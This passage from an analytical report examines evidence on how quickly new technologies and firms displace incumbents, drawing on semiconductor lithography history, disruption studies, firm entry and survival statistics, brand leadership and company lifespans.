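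The coding of the cases is a more serious weakness. Adner and Kapoor measured problems with each tool's masks and resists, its complements, by counting articles about these problems in the industry's leading journal. Tools with more than the average of 4.6 articles went in the high group. They counted articles only up to five years after a tool's launch, though a ten-year window gave consistent results. The experts agreed with the grouping, but most of the outcomes were already known when they gave their opinions.

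Adner and Kapoor's measure of the old tool's room for improvement is partly circular. It compares the best old tool on sale when the rival appeared with the best one sold afterwards. A tool that keeps its customers for eleven years has eleven more years to improve, so slow displacement could cause the improvement as well as result from it. They concede that they measured actual improvement, not the potential for it. In their defence, the experts were unanimous about which technical bottlenecks held each tool back, and most of G-line's improvement came before I-line overtook it.

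The ten cases are also spread thinly across four combinations. Only one transition, from G-line to I-line, tests the prediction about easy complements and an old tool that can still be improved. The predicted sudden fall after a long wait did not happen as described, because neither e-beam nor X-ray ever took off. Adner and Kapoor count G-line's displacement of the projection tool as evidence that the older tool's strength had been an illusion. This is reasonable, but they supplied the explanation afterwards.

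The study's appendix helps a little by comparing each new tool with every older one that still held a tenth of the market. DUV 248 outsold projection tools after five years, G-line tools after eight, and I-line tools after eleven, so a forecast of when it would outsell the older technology depended on which older tool the forecaster compared it with.

The study leaves out technologies that nobody managed to sell. Toolmakers also worked on ion-beam and electron-projection lithography in the 1970s, and neither got beyond research and development. Counting those two, at most seven of twelve attempts succeeded. The study also measures time to dominance from the first commercial sale, which excludes delays in reaching the market. Those delays still count in full when judging predictions of success made while a tool was in the laboratory.

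In a 2011 version of the paper, Adner and Kapoor forecast that fuel cells would not threaten petrol engines for many years. Many people were trying to predict when fuel cells for cars would be good enough, but Adner and Kapoor argued that the answer hardly mattered because hydrogen filling stations would take decades to build. Hydrogen cars are still rare, which is consistent with the forecast. Naming a date for success would have been harder, and Adner and Kapoor say their approach is better at showing when a technology will not arrive than when it will, which is useful for people who tend to expect change too early.

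### Repeated forecasts of the end of optical lithography

Rebecca Henderson studied the same industry at a time when many of its engineers believed that optical lithography, which uses light to print chips, had nearly reached its limits. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson 1994), which appeared in *Research Policy* the following year, draws on two years of fieldwork and interviews with more than a hundred people. Experts had been confidently predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977. The trade press had called X-ray "Optical's Heir" in 1982, and IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, but optical tools still dominated production.

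The predictions rested on sound physics. Two formulas govern an optical tool:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / NA

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / NA²

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens. The constant k₁ depends on the resist and the process, and k₂ is 0.5. Depth of focus is how far the wafer can sit too high or too low and still receive a sharp image. A larger lens improves the resolution but reduces the depth of focus by a larger factor.

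Around 1980, chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times as large as the resolution, and k₁ was about 1, meaning that resolution was roughly the wavelength divided by the lens's numerical aperture (NA). Setting 0.5/NA² equal to 3/NA gives a largest usable NA of 0.167. Experts thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths below about 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so the best possible resolution was 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 micrometres. They expected that chipmakers would need finer patterns before 1990 and would have to buy X-ray or electron-beam tools to make them.

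The formulas were right, but every number the experts had put into them except k₂ could be changed. Chipmakers learned to hold their wafers more precisely, and by the early 1990s the leading factories accepted a depth of focus equal to the resolution. The same calculation then allows an NA of 0.5 and a resolution of 0.48 micrometres. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience with optics, managed to make such lenses. Better resists and process control brought k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research settings. A k₁ of 0.5 lowers the limit to 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the original figure.

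Henderson's explanation is that engineers who had spent years refining one design treated the current lens, the current resist and their customers' current skill as constants. The belief that an old technology is finished can also be self-fulfilling, because a company that holds it will put its research money into the new one.

Meanwhile, the resolution that X-ray tools needed kept rising as optical tools improved. Engineers had designed the first X-ray tools to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they needed to print features of about 0.1 micrometres to replace optical tools. This required much finer masks. Henderson puts most weight on the unexpected improvement of optical tools, whereas Adner and Kapoor attribute the failure of X-ray largely to its lack of complements, such as good masks. The two causes worked together, because optical tools kept improving while X-ray tools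 lacked good masks.

Henderson reported in 1994 that industry experts then put the limit for optical tools at about 0.20 micrometres and that, at the industry's pace at the time, leading factories would replace these tools within three to four years. This was also wrong, as the optical technology DUV 248 reached 0.13 micrometres in 2001. That was far beyond the industry's 1991 roadmap, which had put the limit for DUV 248 at 0.25 micrometres. The 1997 roadmap lowered the limit to 0.15 and the 1999 one to 0.13.

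Forecasts repeatedly predicted too early that other technologies would replace optical lithography in chipmaking. Griff Resor described in the trade press a roadmap that gave optical lithography six more years, after which one of four "next-generation" technologies, including extreme-ultraviolet lithography, would have to print features of 0.10 micrometres. Semiconductor Digest's *So many options, so little time* reported that the 1999 roadmap listed up to five options for that size and called for at least one to be ready by 2002. It criticised the roadmap for overlooking how much further optical methods could be extended. Hogan (2002), in *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?*, reported that late in 2002 conventional wisdom still held that fundamental changes were coming. SemiWiki later put the reach of optical tools at the 14-nanometre chip generation, although the names of recent generations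 no longer match the size of any particular feature on the chip.

### Extreme ultraviolet, the successor that arrived

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) eventually succeeded. Air and glass absorb its 13.5-nanometre light, so the tool has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. For years the main obstacle was the light source, which hits tiny drops of molten tin with a laser and was too weak to expose wafers at a profitable speed. Samsung began volume production with EUV in 2018, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2019, more than fifteen years after the roadmap's target date for a successor.

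Much of this delay falls outside Adner and Kapoor's scheme because they would class the light source as a component, and trouble with components keeps a tool off the market or makes it a poor tool. The other half of the scheme, which concerns extending the old technology, fits well. While EUV was late, chipmakers extended the use of immersion tools by exposing the same layer two, three or four times with slightly different patterns, which was expensive but worked.

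Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography has not replaced the older optical tools, though people began predicting their end more than thirty years ago. Chipmakers use EUV for the finest layers of the most advanced chips and print most other layers with deep ultraviolet. In 2024, ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, sold about three times as many deep ultraviolet immersion machines as EUV machines. EUV machines cost far more each, so the gap in revenue was much smaller.

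### Old technologies that improve under threat

Adner and Kapoor found three reasons why old lithography tools improved after a rival had appeared. Canon worked on G-line to get more out of a product it already made. The lens materials that engineers developed for DUV 157 also made better lenses for the older DUV 193. When DUV 193 was itself late, the whole industry agreed to move research money back to DUV 248 so that chips could keep shrinking on schedule. A delay in a new technology can therefore lead to improvements in the old one that delay the new one further.

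Between 1978 and 1992, electronic fuel injection was replacing the car carburettor, the older device for mixing fuel with air. According to INSEAD Knowledge, some manufacturers improved their carburettors and others combined them with the new electronics, and both responses slowed the switch, which gave firms extra time that they used to adapt.

Some of the old technology's apparent improvement may be an illusion, however. The management scholar Daniel Snow, whose work Rita McGrath summarises, found that users abandon the old technology first where it performs worst. Suppose half of all cars run well on a carburettor and half run badly. If only the second half switch to fuel injection, the average carburettor on the road performs much better although nobody has improved one. Snow also found real gains, some from borrowing parts of the new technology and some from concentrating on the remaining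 customers.

An old technology can also survive by retreating to customers for whom it is still the better choice. *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats* (Adner and Snow, 2010) describes this strategy alongside the more familiar one of racing against the new technology. *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies* (Klein, 2009) gives the example of one-way pagers, which hospitals kept using because the pagers' weak signals interfere less with medical equipment. A pager maker that depends on hospital orders has still lost most of its market, so a forecast that mobile phones would displace pagers was right, though it was premature to predict that pagers would disappear.

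In *Strategic Responses to Technological Threats* (1976), Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel studied what happens to sales of an old technology once a rival appears. They covered 22 firms in seven industries, including makers of steam locomotives facing diesel, vacuum tubes facing the transistor, and fountain pens facing the ballpoint. In four of the industries, sales of the old technology kept growing after the new one came to market. Where sales declined, the new technology took roughly five to fourteen years from its first commercial sale to overtake the old one in dollar sales. The old technology reached its highest level of technical development after the rival appeared.

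These results agree well with those from lithography, even though the products are very different. But Cooper and Schendel studied only seven industries, and they chose ones in which the threat was serious enough for people to remember. Growth in sales also does not prove that the old technology was holding its position, because its sales can rise in a growing market while its share falls, as with shops.

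Two of the seven threats, nuclear reactors and electric razors, have still not displaced the old technology after half a century. Nuclear reactors, which compete with the boilers of coal, oil and gas power stations, now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, while fossil fuels supply more than half. Most people who shave still buy blades.

### Whether newer technologies spread faster

These histories are all old, and they would be a poor guide if replacement had since become much faster. The largest body of evidence on the question comes from Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, whose *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimated adoption lags, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the previous two centuries. The average lag was 45 years. Lags varied a great deal between countries and between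 technologies, and were shorter for newer technologies.

This is evidence of acceleration, and a forecaster would be wrong to apply a base rate from railways or the telegraph to a phone app. But an adoption lag measures only how long a technology takes to reach a country, so a shorter lag need not mean faster replacement. A country where a few hundred people have bought a computer has adopted computers by this measure, even if typewriters still fill its offices. Comin and Martí Mestieri later separated arrival from intensity of use, and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived while falling further behind in how intensively people used it.

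Part of the acceleration could also arise because newer technologies have been observed for less time. A technology invented in 1990 cannot show a lag of more than 20 years in a study published in 2010, and there is no estimate for the countries it had not yet reached. Steamships had existed for more than a century and a half, so even very late arrivals could be counted. This cannot account for the whole trend, since some recent technologies, such as mobile phones, have reached nearly every country, but it exaggerates the difference between old and new technologies.

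Transitions between lithography tools have not steadily become faster. The first two of the 1970s took two years each, those that began in 1988 and 1996 took eleven years each, and the one that began in 2005 took four. The length of a transition depended more on what the new tool required from suppliers than on the decade in which it appeared.

### Which cases the histories include

Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation owes much of its influence to case histories, which makes it a good place to see what a choice of cases can do. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took the 77 cases that Christensen and co-author Michael Raynor had used to illustrate the theory in two books, and put them to 79 experts on the industries concerned. They asked about four elements of the theory:

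- The incumbents were improving their products step by step.
- The improvement had gone beyond what customers needed.
- The incumbents had the ability to respond to the newcomer.
- The newcomer's disruption left them floundering.

Only the seven cases already mentioned, or 9 per cent, had all four.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it predicts trouble for incumbents only where customers already have more performance than they need, so cases without that condition do not test it. Requiring all four elements is also a strict test, because a case can narrowly miss one, and experts looking back over decades may disagree about whether a product had exceeded its customers' needs. Later in 2015, Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald restated the theory in *Harvard Business Review* and said that Uber, a popular example, did not qualify.

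Christensen complained that other people use the term loosely, but that cannot explain the result, because Christensen and Raynor chose the 77 cases themselves. If the theory holds only under rare conditions, it may still be correct, but it covers far fewer markets than its popularity suggests. A forecaster who sees a cheaper, simpler rival should first find out whether the incumbent's product gives customers more than they need.

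Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, avoided hand-picking cases by including every technology that firms had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. They counted technologies as separate if they worked on different scientific principles, as LEDs and filament bulbs do. This gave them 36 technologies, which they followed for an average of 50 years.

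Of the 36 technologies, 45 per cent never overtook the dominant one in any respect. Another 33 per cent overtook it in performance but did not produce a new leading firm. Only eight technologies, or 22 per cent, both overtook it in performance and produced a new leading firm. Across the sample, the change of leading firm came about ten years after the change in performance. Filament bulbs outsold better-performing lamps for decades.

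Christensen's pattern, in which a newcomer with an inferior product displaces the leading firm, was rarer still and accounted for two of the eight changes of leader. Firms already in the market caused most of these changes. Of the technologies that entered with worse performance, 88 per cent initially cost more than the dominant technology. Technologies that entered at a lower price, however, were more likely to displace the dominant one.

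These proportions probably understate what recent entrants will achieve, because some had not had much time. Sood and Tellis split the sample at 1960 and found more disruption among the later technologies, which fits Comin and Hobijn's finding of acceleration. However, Sood and Tellis chose only markets with at least two technologies and wanted some overlap with earlier research, so their seven markets include several well-known cases of replacement. The base rate for markets in general could well be lower.

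Most people learn about replacement from cases chosen much less carefully. Kodak and Blockbuster are the usual examples of firms that responded too slowly. *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies* (Birkinshaw, 2023) also discusses firms that moved too early and lost heavily, such as General Motors with its EV1 electric car and Time Warner with its AOL merger. Stories about moving too early get less attention, partly because people soon lose interest in a threat that came to nothing.

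Someone who collects examples of famous survivors, such as vinyl records, mainframes and optical lithography, will make the opposite mistake and come to doubt every forecast of decline. strategy+business' *Riding out the wave of disruption* reports a model of American music sales data in which most buyers switched from CDs to digital files almost immediately, and those who used both formats had dwindled away by the fifth year. When digital files came on sale, some analysts had predicted that older listeners would always stay with CDs and that music stores would survive.

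A history of lithography that covered only proximity, projection, G-line and immersion tools would suggest that a better tool wins in about three years, while one that covered only X-ray, e-beam and DUV 157 would suggest that it never wins. Adner and Kapoor's list is valuable because it includes both groups, along with the three tools that took seven or eleven years.

Even a complete list of replacements depends on what its compiler counts as one technology. Adner and Kapoor count each generation of tool separately, so the leader lost its lead seven times in under forty years. But eight of their ten generations print with light. Sood and Tellis define a technology by its scientific principle, which would make those eight a single technology that led the market throughout. A company that sold only G-line tools needed the first count, while IBM needed the second when it was deciding whether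 to spend a billion dollars on X-rays.

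## Statistics on entry, survival and loss of leadership

Statistics on firms avoid much of the selection problem in histories of replacement, because government agencies record nearly every employer that opens or closes, and economists have tracked the largest firms in each industry for several decades. The figures cover firms, not technologies, so a forecaster has to check what each one measures before using it.

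### Most entrants are small and soon gone

Timothy Dunne, Mark Roberts and Larry Samuelson produced the classic American figures in *Patterns of Firm Entry and Exit in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (1988), using five censuses of manufacturers between 1963 and 1982. Excluding the smallest firms, nearly two in five firms in an average industry at each census had entered since the previous one. These entrants made about 16 per cent of the industry's output and were, on average, less than a third the size of established firms. About 62 per cent of entrants left the industry within five years, and 80 per cent within ten. Actual survival was lower, because the censuses missed firms that opened and closed between them. The surviving entrants grew, but not enough to make up for those that left, so each generation's combined market share shrank as it aged.

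Paul Geroski's survey of such studies, *What Do We Know about Entry?* (1995), found that many firms enter most markets every year but take very little of the sales. Even a successful entrant may need more than a decade to reach the size of the average incumbent. The market leader is usually much larger than that, so even successful entrants rarely overtake it within three years, and forecasts that a start-up will do so are usually too optimistic.

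Established firms entering from other industries belong in a different reference class from start-ups. Dunne and co-authors found that when such firms built a plant in the new market, they started larger and survived longer than brand-new firms. Apple was thirty years old when it announced its first phone, so a survival rate for start-ups would have been little help in estimating its chances.

Current official figures resemble the older ones. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new business establishments close within a year, half within five years and roughly two-thirds within ten. An establishment is a single workplace, so these figures include new branches of existing companies. They also include closures that the owners did not see as failures. Brian Headd, an economist at the US Small Business Administration, found that about a third of owners who had closed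 a business considered it successful when they closed it.

New firms fell from 12 or 13 per cent of American firms each year in the 1980s to about 8 per cent in the 2010s. According to the Economic Innovation Group (2017), a Washington think tank, an average of 117,300 more firms opened than closed each year from 1977 to 2007, and from 2008 closures outnumbered openings. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2014) noted that the industry mix had shifted towards industries where more firms start, so this shift cannot explain the fall. Much of the decline therefore took place among firms of the same industry, size and age.

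Entrants also contribute less to economic growth by displacing incumbents than the popularity of "disruption" suggests. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why ‘Creative Disruption’ Is Overblown* (2017), the economists Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow attribute 13 per cent of American growth between 2003 and 2013 to entrants that displaced incumbents, and far more to incumbents that improved their own products.

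Leaders did not grow safer in the first twenty years after 1980, even though entry was falling.

### How often a top-four firm drops out

In *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) ranked the firms in each American industry by sales and checked whether the top four were still in the top four later. They report that a leader's chance of losing its place rose for several decades from 1970 and has fallen sharply since 2000. Until the end of the century, entry fell while the displacement of leaders rose, so the entry rate is a poor guide to how safe a leader is.

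*Declining Industrial Disruption*, by Bessen, Denk and colleagues, defines the displacement rate as the likelihood that one of an industry's top four firms "will no longer be a leader four years later". Bessen wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How technology is slowing innovation* (2022) that this four-year chance fell from over 20 per cent in the late 1990s to around 10 per cent. Michel's summary for SSTI, an American organisation concerned with regional innovation policy, refers to "annual displacement incidents", which suggests a yearly chance. The word "annual" may have come from the fact that economists can recalculate the four-year rate every year.

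The 10 per cent is a four-year rate, which implies that 23 per cent of today's top-four firms will drop out within ten years. Mistaking it for a yearly rate raises that estimate to about 65 per cent. An average industry now loses one of its four leaders about every ten years, compared with about every five in the late 1990s.

Displacement of leaders peaked in the late 1990s, so "half the rate of the 1990s" makes leaders sound more secure by historical standards than they are. Michel notes that turnover among the 100 largest firms followed the same path and has returned to lows last seen in the 1970s. Christensen published *The Innovator's Dilemma*, which made disruption famous, in 1997. Managers who formed their expectations at that time saw leaders displaced at about twice the later rate.

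The measure counts a firm as displaced when it drops out of its industry's top four. A firm that slips from first to third therefore still counts as a leader, while one that slips from fourth to fifth counts as displaced even if it was never first. The measure also misses the decline of a whole industry. Bessen and colleagues give the example of newspapers, which have lost much of their business to the internet, although a newspaper company can remain among the four largest throughout.

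Other rankings produce different trends. Bennett, a professor of strategy, found that large firms have become more likely to stay in the top ranks since the 1970s, but that the year-to-year persistence of profits has not followed the same trend. The Financial Times article *Superstar companies also feel the threat of disruption* describes a McKinsey Global Institute report that ranks companies by economic profit, meaning profit after the cost of capital. In every business cycle, about half of the companies in the top tenth fell out of it, and 40 per cent of those fell to the bottom tenth. A company can lose a lot of money in a recession and still sell more than anyone else, so changes in profit rankings are a poor measure of changes in market leadership.

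### Software as the leaders' protection

*Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000* (Bessen, 2022) attributes the decline to software that large firms write for their own use. Chain stores used to cut costs by standardising, which left room for smaller rivals that knew what local customers wanted. According to Bessen, software lets chains offer local variety while keeping costs low. Walmart's systems share information about new products and changing demand between stores, let managers adjust their stock to local tastes, and organise the resulting deliveries. A small retailer may have a better idea for a shop, but it cannot match the selection, so it grows more slowly than it once would have.

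Leading firms have little reason to share their proprietary software systems. Bessen (2021), in *Unlocking Frontier Technology*, contrasts these systems with the automatic transmission, which General Motors introduced in 1940 and licensed to Ford and others. By the early 1950s every major American carmaker offered one. Walmart, by contrast, would mainly have strengthened a competitor by licensing its software to Sears. In 2019 American firms spent $234 billion on custom and in-house software, almost as much as they invested in industrial equipment excluding information technology.

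Bessen and colleagues estimate that leading firms' investments in their own information technology can account for most of the decline in displacement, and conclude that the relationship appears to be causal. Displacement began to fall around 2000, when leaders' software spending rose sharply relative to that of the firms just below them. The gaps between the two groups in acquisitions, economies of scale, research spending and lobbying did not change at that time. The decline occurred only in industries where the top firms had invested in their own information technology. In those industries, smaller innovative firms grew more slowly when the leaders invested heavily.

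A firm may also invest more because it expects to keep its customers, so causation between software and security could run in either direction. The timing and the differences between industries make the reverse explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The data are also rough. In *Thoughts on the Changing US Business Landscape* (2020), the economist John Van Reenen pointed out that the paper estimated each firm's own software from the number of its IT workers on LinkedIn, and took sales from company accounts, which cover only listed firms and combine their business worldwide. He accepted that intangible investments such as software explain some of the recent trends, but asked how much they explain and what caused the investments to rise.

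Bessen rejects lax merger control as the cause of the decline in displacement because leading firms have bought fewer companies since the late 1990s. That is good evidence against the theory that leaders stay on top by buying their challengers. But fewer mergers among leaders could also lower the recorded rate of displacement, because a leader bought by another drops out of the top four and counts as displaced unless the measure excludes mergers.

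In *Software availability and entry*, Bennett and Hall found that industries in which more software was available had more entry, and more exit by the oldest and most established firms. This appears to contradict Bessen's result, but they can both be true, because Bennett and Hall studied software that becomes available to an industry, while Bessen's account concerns systems that a leader builds and keeps. A start-up can rent accounting software, and it can rent servers since Amazon opened its computing infrastructure to paying customers, but it cannot rent Walmart's logistics.

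Small firms may also decide that they cannot compete with such systems. Bessen and Wang (2024) used confidential US census data in *The Intangible Divide* to show that a few hundred firms dominate the growth of investment in software, research and advertising, and that firms invest significantly less in innovation when their rivals invest more.

### The dispute over declining dynamism

Business dynamism is the rate at which firms open, grow, shrink and close, and workers move between them. By most measures it has declined in the United States since about 1980. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) gives four possible explanations, including information technology, which could all be partly right. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who collected the evidence in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism*, offer another. In their model, two firms compete in each market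 and the one behind learns from the one ahead. If that learning slows, the gap widens, which discourages the follower and reduces the pressure on the leader. They argue in EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) that slower learning can account for most of the decline. The software Bessen describes could be one reason why followers learn less.

*No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024), published by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, rejects the argument that the gap between leaders and followers produces market power, which then reduces entry and growth. The part about market power is the easiest to test. Economists measure market power by the markup, which is how far a product's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. One widely cited estimate has the average markup of listed American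 companies rising from 20 per cent in 1980 to 60 per cent in the 2010s, over the same decades that dynamism fell.

Albrecht and Decker (2025), in *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries*, tested whether rising markups were connected to declining business dynamism. If higher markups reduced dynamism, it should have fallen most in the industries where markups rose most. They compared the early 1980s with the late 2010s and also examined year-to-year changes, using several measures of markups and four of dynamism: the share of new firms, the share of jobs in new firms, the movement of jobs between employers, and the share of jobs in fast-growing firms. They found no consistent negative relationship and sometimes a positive one. Large increases in markups and large declines in dynamism mostly occurred in different industries.

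A few calculations were exceptions and showed a modest negative relationship. Some of these counted new firms regardless of size, and others inferred the markup from labour's share of costs. The comparison covers broad industries, leaves out the pandemic, when entry picked up, and relies in part on a method of estimating markups that other economists dispute. Albrecht and Decker got much the same answer with alternative measures built from national accounts, so it is unlikely that one faulty markup series explains the result.

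None of their four measures counts leaders that lose their position, but Bessen and colleagues tested this directly and found that higher markups were associated with more displacement, possibly because high margins attract challengers. Both sets of results are evidence against treating an incumbent's large profits as proof that its position is safe.

### Brands that led for decades

In marketing research, estimates of how long brands keep their lead can depend heavily on which brands a study includes. Studies in the 1980s suggested that the first company to sell a new type of product usually kept a large market share for good. Many of them used a database of businesses that were still operating, whose managers reported whether the business had been a pioneer. The data therefore left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt, and could count a successful latecomer as a pioneer if its managers sincerely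 believed it had been first.

*Pioneer Advantage* (1993), by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, avoided both problems by reconstructing the history of 50 product categories from publications of the time. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, their average market share was 10 per cent, and they were the current leaders in only 11 per cent of categories. Pampers, for instance, entered the disposable nappy market decades after Chux. Tellis also co-wrote the studies of 36 technologies and of dual users.

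The early leaders, the brands that led when their category began to grow quickly, had entered 13 years after the pioneers on average. Only 8 per cent of them had failed, and 53 per cent of the categories still had the same leader when the study ended. An entrant's lead is therefore weak evidence of lasting leadership if most customers haven't joined the market yet, and considerably better evidence if it was established during fast growth.

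Over longer periods even strong brands lose first place. Golder checked where the leading brands of 1923 in 100 product categories stood in 1997, and found that 23 per cent were still first and 28 per cent had disappeared. This contradicted a well-known 1983 article in *Advertising Age*, which reported that 19 of 25 leading brands from 1923 were still first. Both used the same original survey, but the article's 25 brands had been picked from the 100, and the brands people remembered in 1983 were likely to be those that had survived.

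Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra later extended the work to 125 categories between 1921 and 2005. They found that leading brands kept their position less often in recent periods than in earlier ones. Leadership lasted longer in food and household supplies than in durable goods and clothing, and brands that lost the lead rarely regained it. The decline in how often leaders kept their position seems to conflict with Bessen's finding that leaders have become safer, but the brand data end in 2005, and Bessen and colleagues also found that displacement rose from 1970 to 2000.

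### Whether company lifespans are shrinking

Business writers often claim that companies die younger than they used to. The best-known version of this claim is in Richard Foster and Sarah Kaplan's *Creative Destruction* (2001). The book reports that in the 1920s and 1930s about 1.5 per cent of the companies in Standard & Poor's index of leading American shares left it each year, so a new member could expect to stay for more than 65 years. By 1998 nearly 10 per cent were leaving each year, which implied a stay of ten years. The consultancy Innosight, where Foster later worked, reported in 2012 that average tenure in the S&P 500 had fallen from 61 years in 1958 to 18.

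These figures measure time in the index, not company lifespans, and some are calculated rather than observed. Standard & Poor's predecessor published its first index in 1923, so by 1958 no company could have belonged for more than 35 years. The larger figures come from dividing one by the yearly rate of departure (1/0.015 is 67, and 1/0.10 is 10), which gives the average stay only if the rate never changes. The year 1998 fell in the middle of a merger boom, so projecting its rate forward for decades is likely to understate how long companies stay.

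Companies can also leave an index without declining, because another company buys them, their owners take them private, or other firms grow faster. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues used data on more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009 to estimate that half of any group disappears from stock-market records in about ten years. Mergers and acquisitions were the most common reason.

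The Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest American companies by revenue, produces similar confusion. The economist Mark Perry compared the 1955 and 2019 lists, found that only about a tenth of the companies were on both, and wrote that turnover "is speeding up". Mind Matters (2021) quotes the claim and calls it largely a myth. Two lists can give an average rate of turnover between their dates, but they can't show that the rate has changed. Also, the main list included only manufacturing and mining companies until 1995, so a steelmaker on the 1955 list could have dropped off later because *Fortune* had started to count banks and retailers.

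Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025), in *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, made a fairer comparison. They took the 388 industrial companies among *Fortune*'s top 1,000 in 2018 and set them against the 388 largest industrial companies of 1955, whose original names they recovered from the printed magazine. What had become of the 1955 companies by 2018 was as follows:

| Outcome by 2018 | Share of 1955 companies |
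|---|---|
| Still on the list | 21% |
| Bought by a company on the list | 21% |
| Bought by a foreign company | 22% |
| Other outcomes | 36% |

If every company missing from the 2018 list counts as lost, companies disappeared at about 2.4 per cent a year. The rate falls to 1.4 per cent if those bought by another company on the list count as survivors, and to 0.7 per cent if those bought by foreign companies do too. Neither extreme is right for every case. PepsiCo bought Quaker Oats, whose products are still sold, whereas U.S. Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy. A forecaster who wants to know when a product will lose its market should keep tracking the product after a merger.

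People who argue that large companies have become almost impossible to displace draw on the same lists. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) summarises an analysis in *The Economist*, which found that only 52 of the Fortune 500 had started after 1990 and that the companies' average age had risen from 75 to 90. Ma and colleagues find the same ageing among the largest industrial firms, whose median age rose from 30 in 1917 to 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018. Companies that started between 1880 and 1920 dominate all three lists, but they are mostly not the same companies. Of the 388 largest industrial firms in 2018, 137 dated from those decades, and only 50 of these had been among the largest in 1955. Harley-Davidson and Xerox were among those that rose later.

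A company can be old without having spent long at the top, so a list full of old companies can still have a lot of turnover. Other sectors have aged much less. The 50 largest retailers and wholesalers had a median age of 62 in 1956 and 75 in 2018, but only nine of the original 50 remained on the list. Macy's had bought eight of the others. Large service companies, many of them in industries that barely existed in 1955, had a median age of 43 in 2018.

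The evidence does not show that corporate lifespans have collapsed or that the same firms stay dominant permanently. The comparison between 1955 and 2018 is more useful to a forecaster than either claim, because it starts with a complete list of firms and tracks every one.

### What an average rate hides

Converting these results into yearly rates makes them easier to compare. The conversion assumes a constant rate, and for the profit ranking it also assumes that a business cycle lasts eight years.

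| Event | Sample | Published figure | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firm leaves its industry | US manufacturing, 1963–82 | 62% in 5 years | 17% |
| Company falls out of the top tenth by economic profit | Large companies | about half per business cycle | 8% |
| Firm leaves its industry's top four | US listed companies, late 1990s | over 20% in 4 years | over 5% |
| Firm leaves its industry's top four | US listed companies, about 2020 | around 10% in 4 years | 2.6% |
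| Large industrial firm leaves the list | US, 1955–2018 | 79% in 63 years | 2.4% |
| Leading brand is no longer first | 100 US product categories, 1923–97 | 77% in 74 years | 2.0% |

The three lowest rates are close even though they come from different samples and periods. This agreement is reassuring but partly a coincidence, because the rates are for different events. The true yearly rate for brands is also a little higher than the table suggests, because comparing two distant dates misses brands that lost the lead and won it back in between.

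These rates are all averages, which may not match the rate in any particular market. Suppose that in nine industries out of ten the leader has a 1 per cent chance of displacement each year, and in the tenth it has a 20 per cent chance. The average is 2.9 per cent, which implies that 14 per cent of leaders are displaced within five years, but the actual figure is 5 per cent in the nine slow industries and 67 per cent in the fast one. Real industries differ this much. By Bessen's measure, the four-year displacement rate for American banks was 14.9 per cent in the 1990s and 10.1 per cent in the 2010s. Among lithography tools, by contrast, the lead passed to a new generation about once every five years.

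That last comparison is also between products and firms. A toolmaker such as Nikon could lead with one generation of tools and also sell the next, so the leading product can change far more often than the leading company.

Broad industry codes also make market leadership hard to measure. Official statistics and company databases place firms in categories such as "software publishers", which includes makers of games, databases and accounting programs. If a new database displaces the market leader, the four largest software publishers may stay the same. Large companies also operate in several industries at once. Amazon appears in most data as a retailer, although it leads the cloud-computing market. Economists have to assign such a company's sales to one industry or divide them by some rule, and the choice affects which firms count as leaders.

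In *Measuring Creative Destruction*, Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2024) estimate the threat from rivals' new technology for each American listed company from 1997 to 2019, rather than relying on averages. They used language models to summarise the technologies each company describes in its annual reports and the recent patents of every other company. They then converted the summaries into lists of numbers and measured how similar they were, giving more weight to valuable patents. A company scores high if rivals have recently patented valuable inventions close to what it sells or how it works.

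The model behind the measure gives a simple formula for the damage from a better rival product:

percentage fall in profit = (θ − 1) × rival's market share × percentage improvement in the rival's quality

Here θ measures how readily customers move between products. If θ is 4 and a rival with a fifth of the market improves its product by 10 per cent, the company loses 6 per cent of its profit. If θ is 2, it loses only 2 per cent. The same improvement by a rival with 1 per cent of the market would reduce the company's profit by 0.3 per cent even when θ is 4, which is why small entrants do little harm at first.

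A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had profit growth about 11 per cent lower over the next year and 29 per cent lower over five years. Its revenue, market share and employment declined too, and the effects increased over time. Kakhbod and colleagues found no link between an industry's exposure and its later productivity growth, but more exposed industries had a wider gap between their fastest- and slowest-growing firms. This suggests that innovation mainly moved business from some firms to others.

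The measure shows how exposed a company is and how its profits respond, but not when the company loses first place. Because it relies on patents and annual reports, it misses trade secrets and new business models. It also excludes innovations by unlisted companies, among them many of the start-ups predicted to displace incumbents.

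## Experiments on whether users switch

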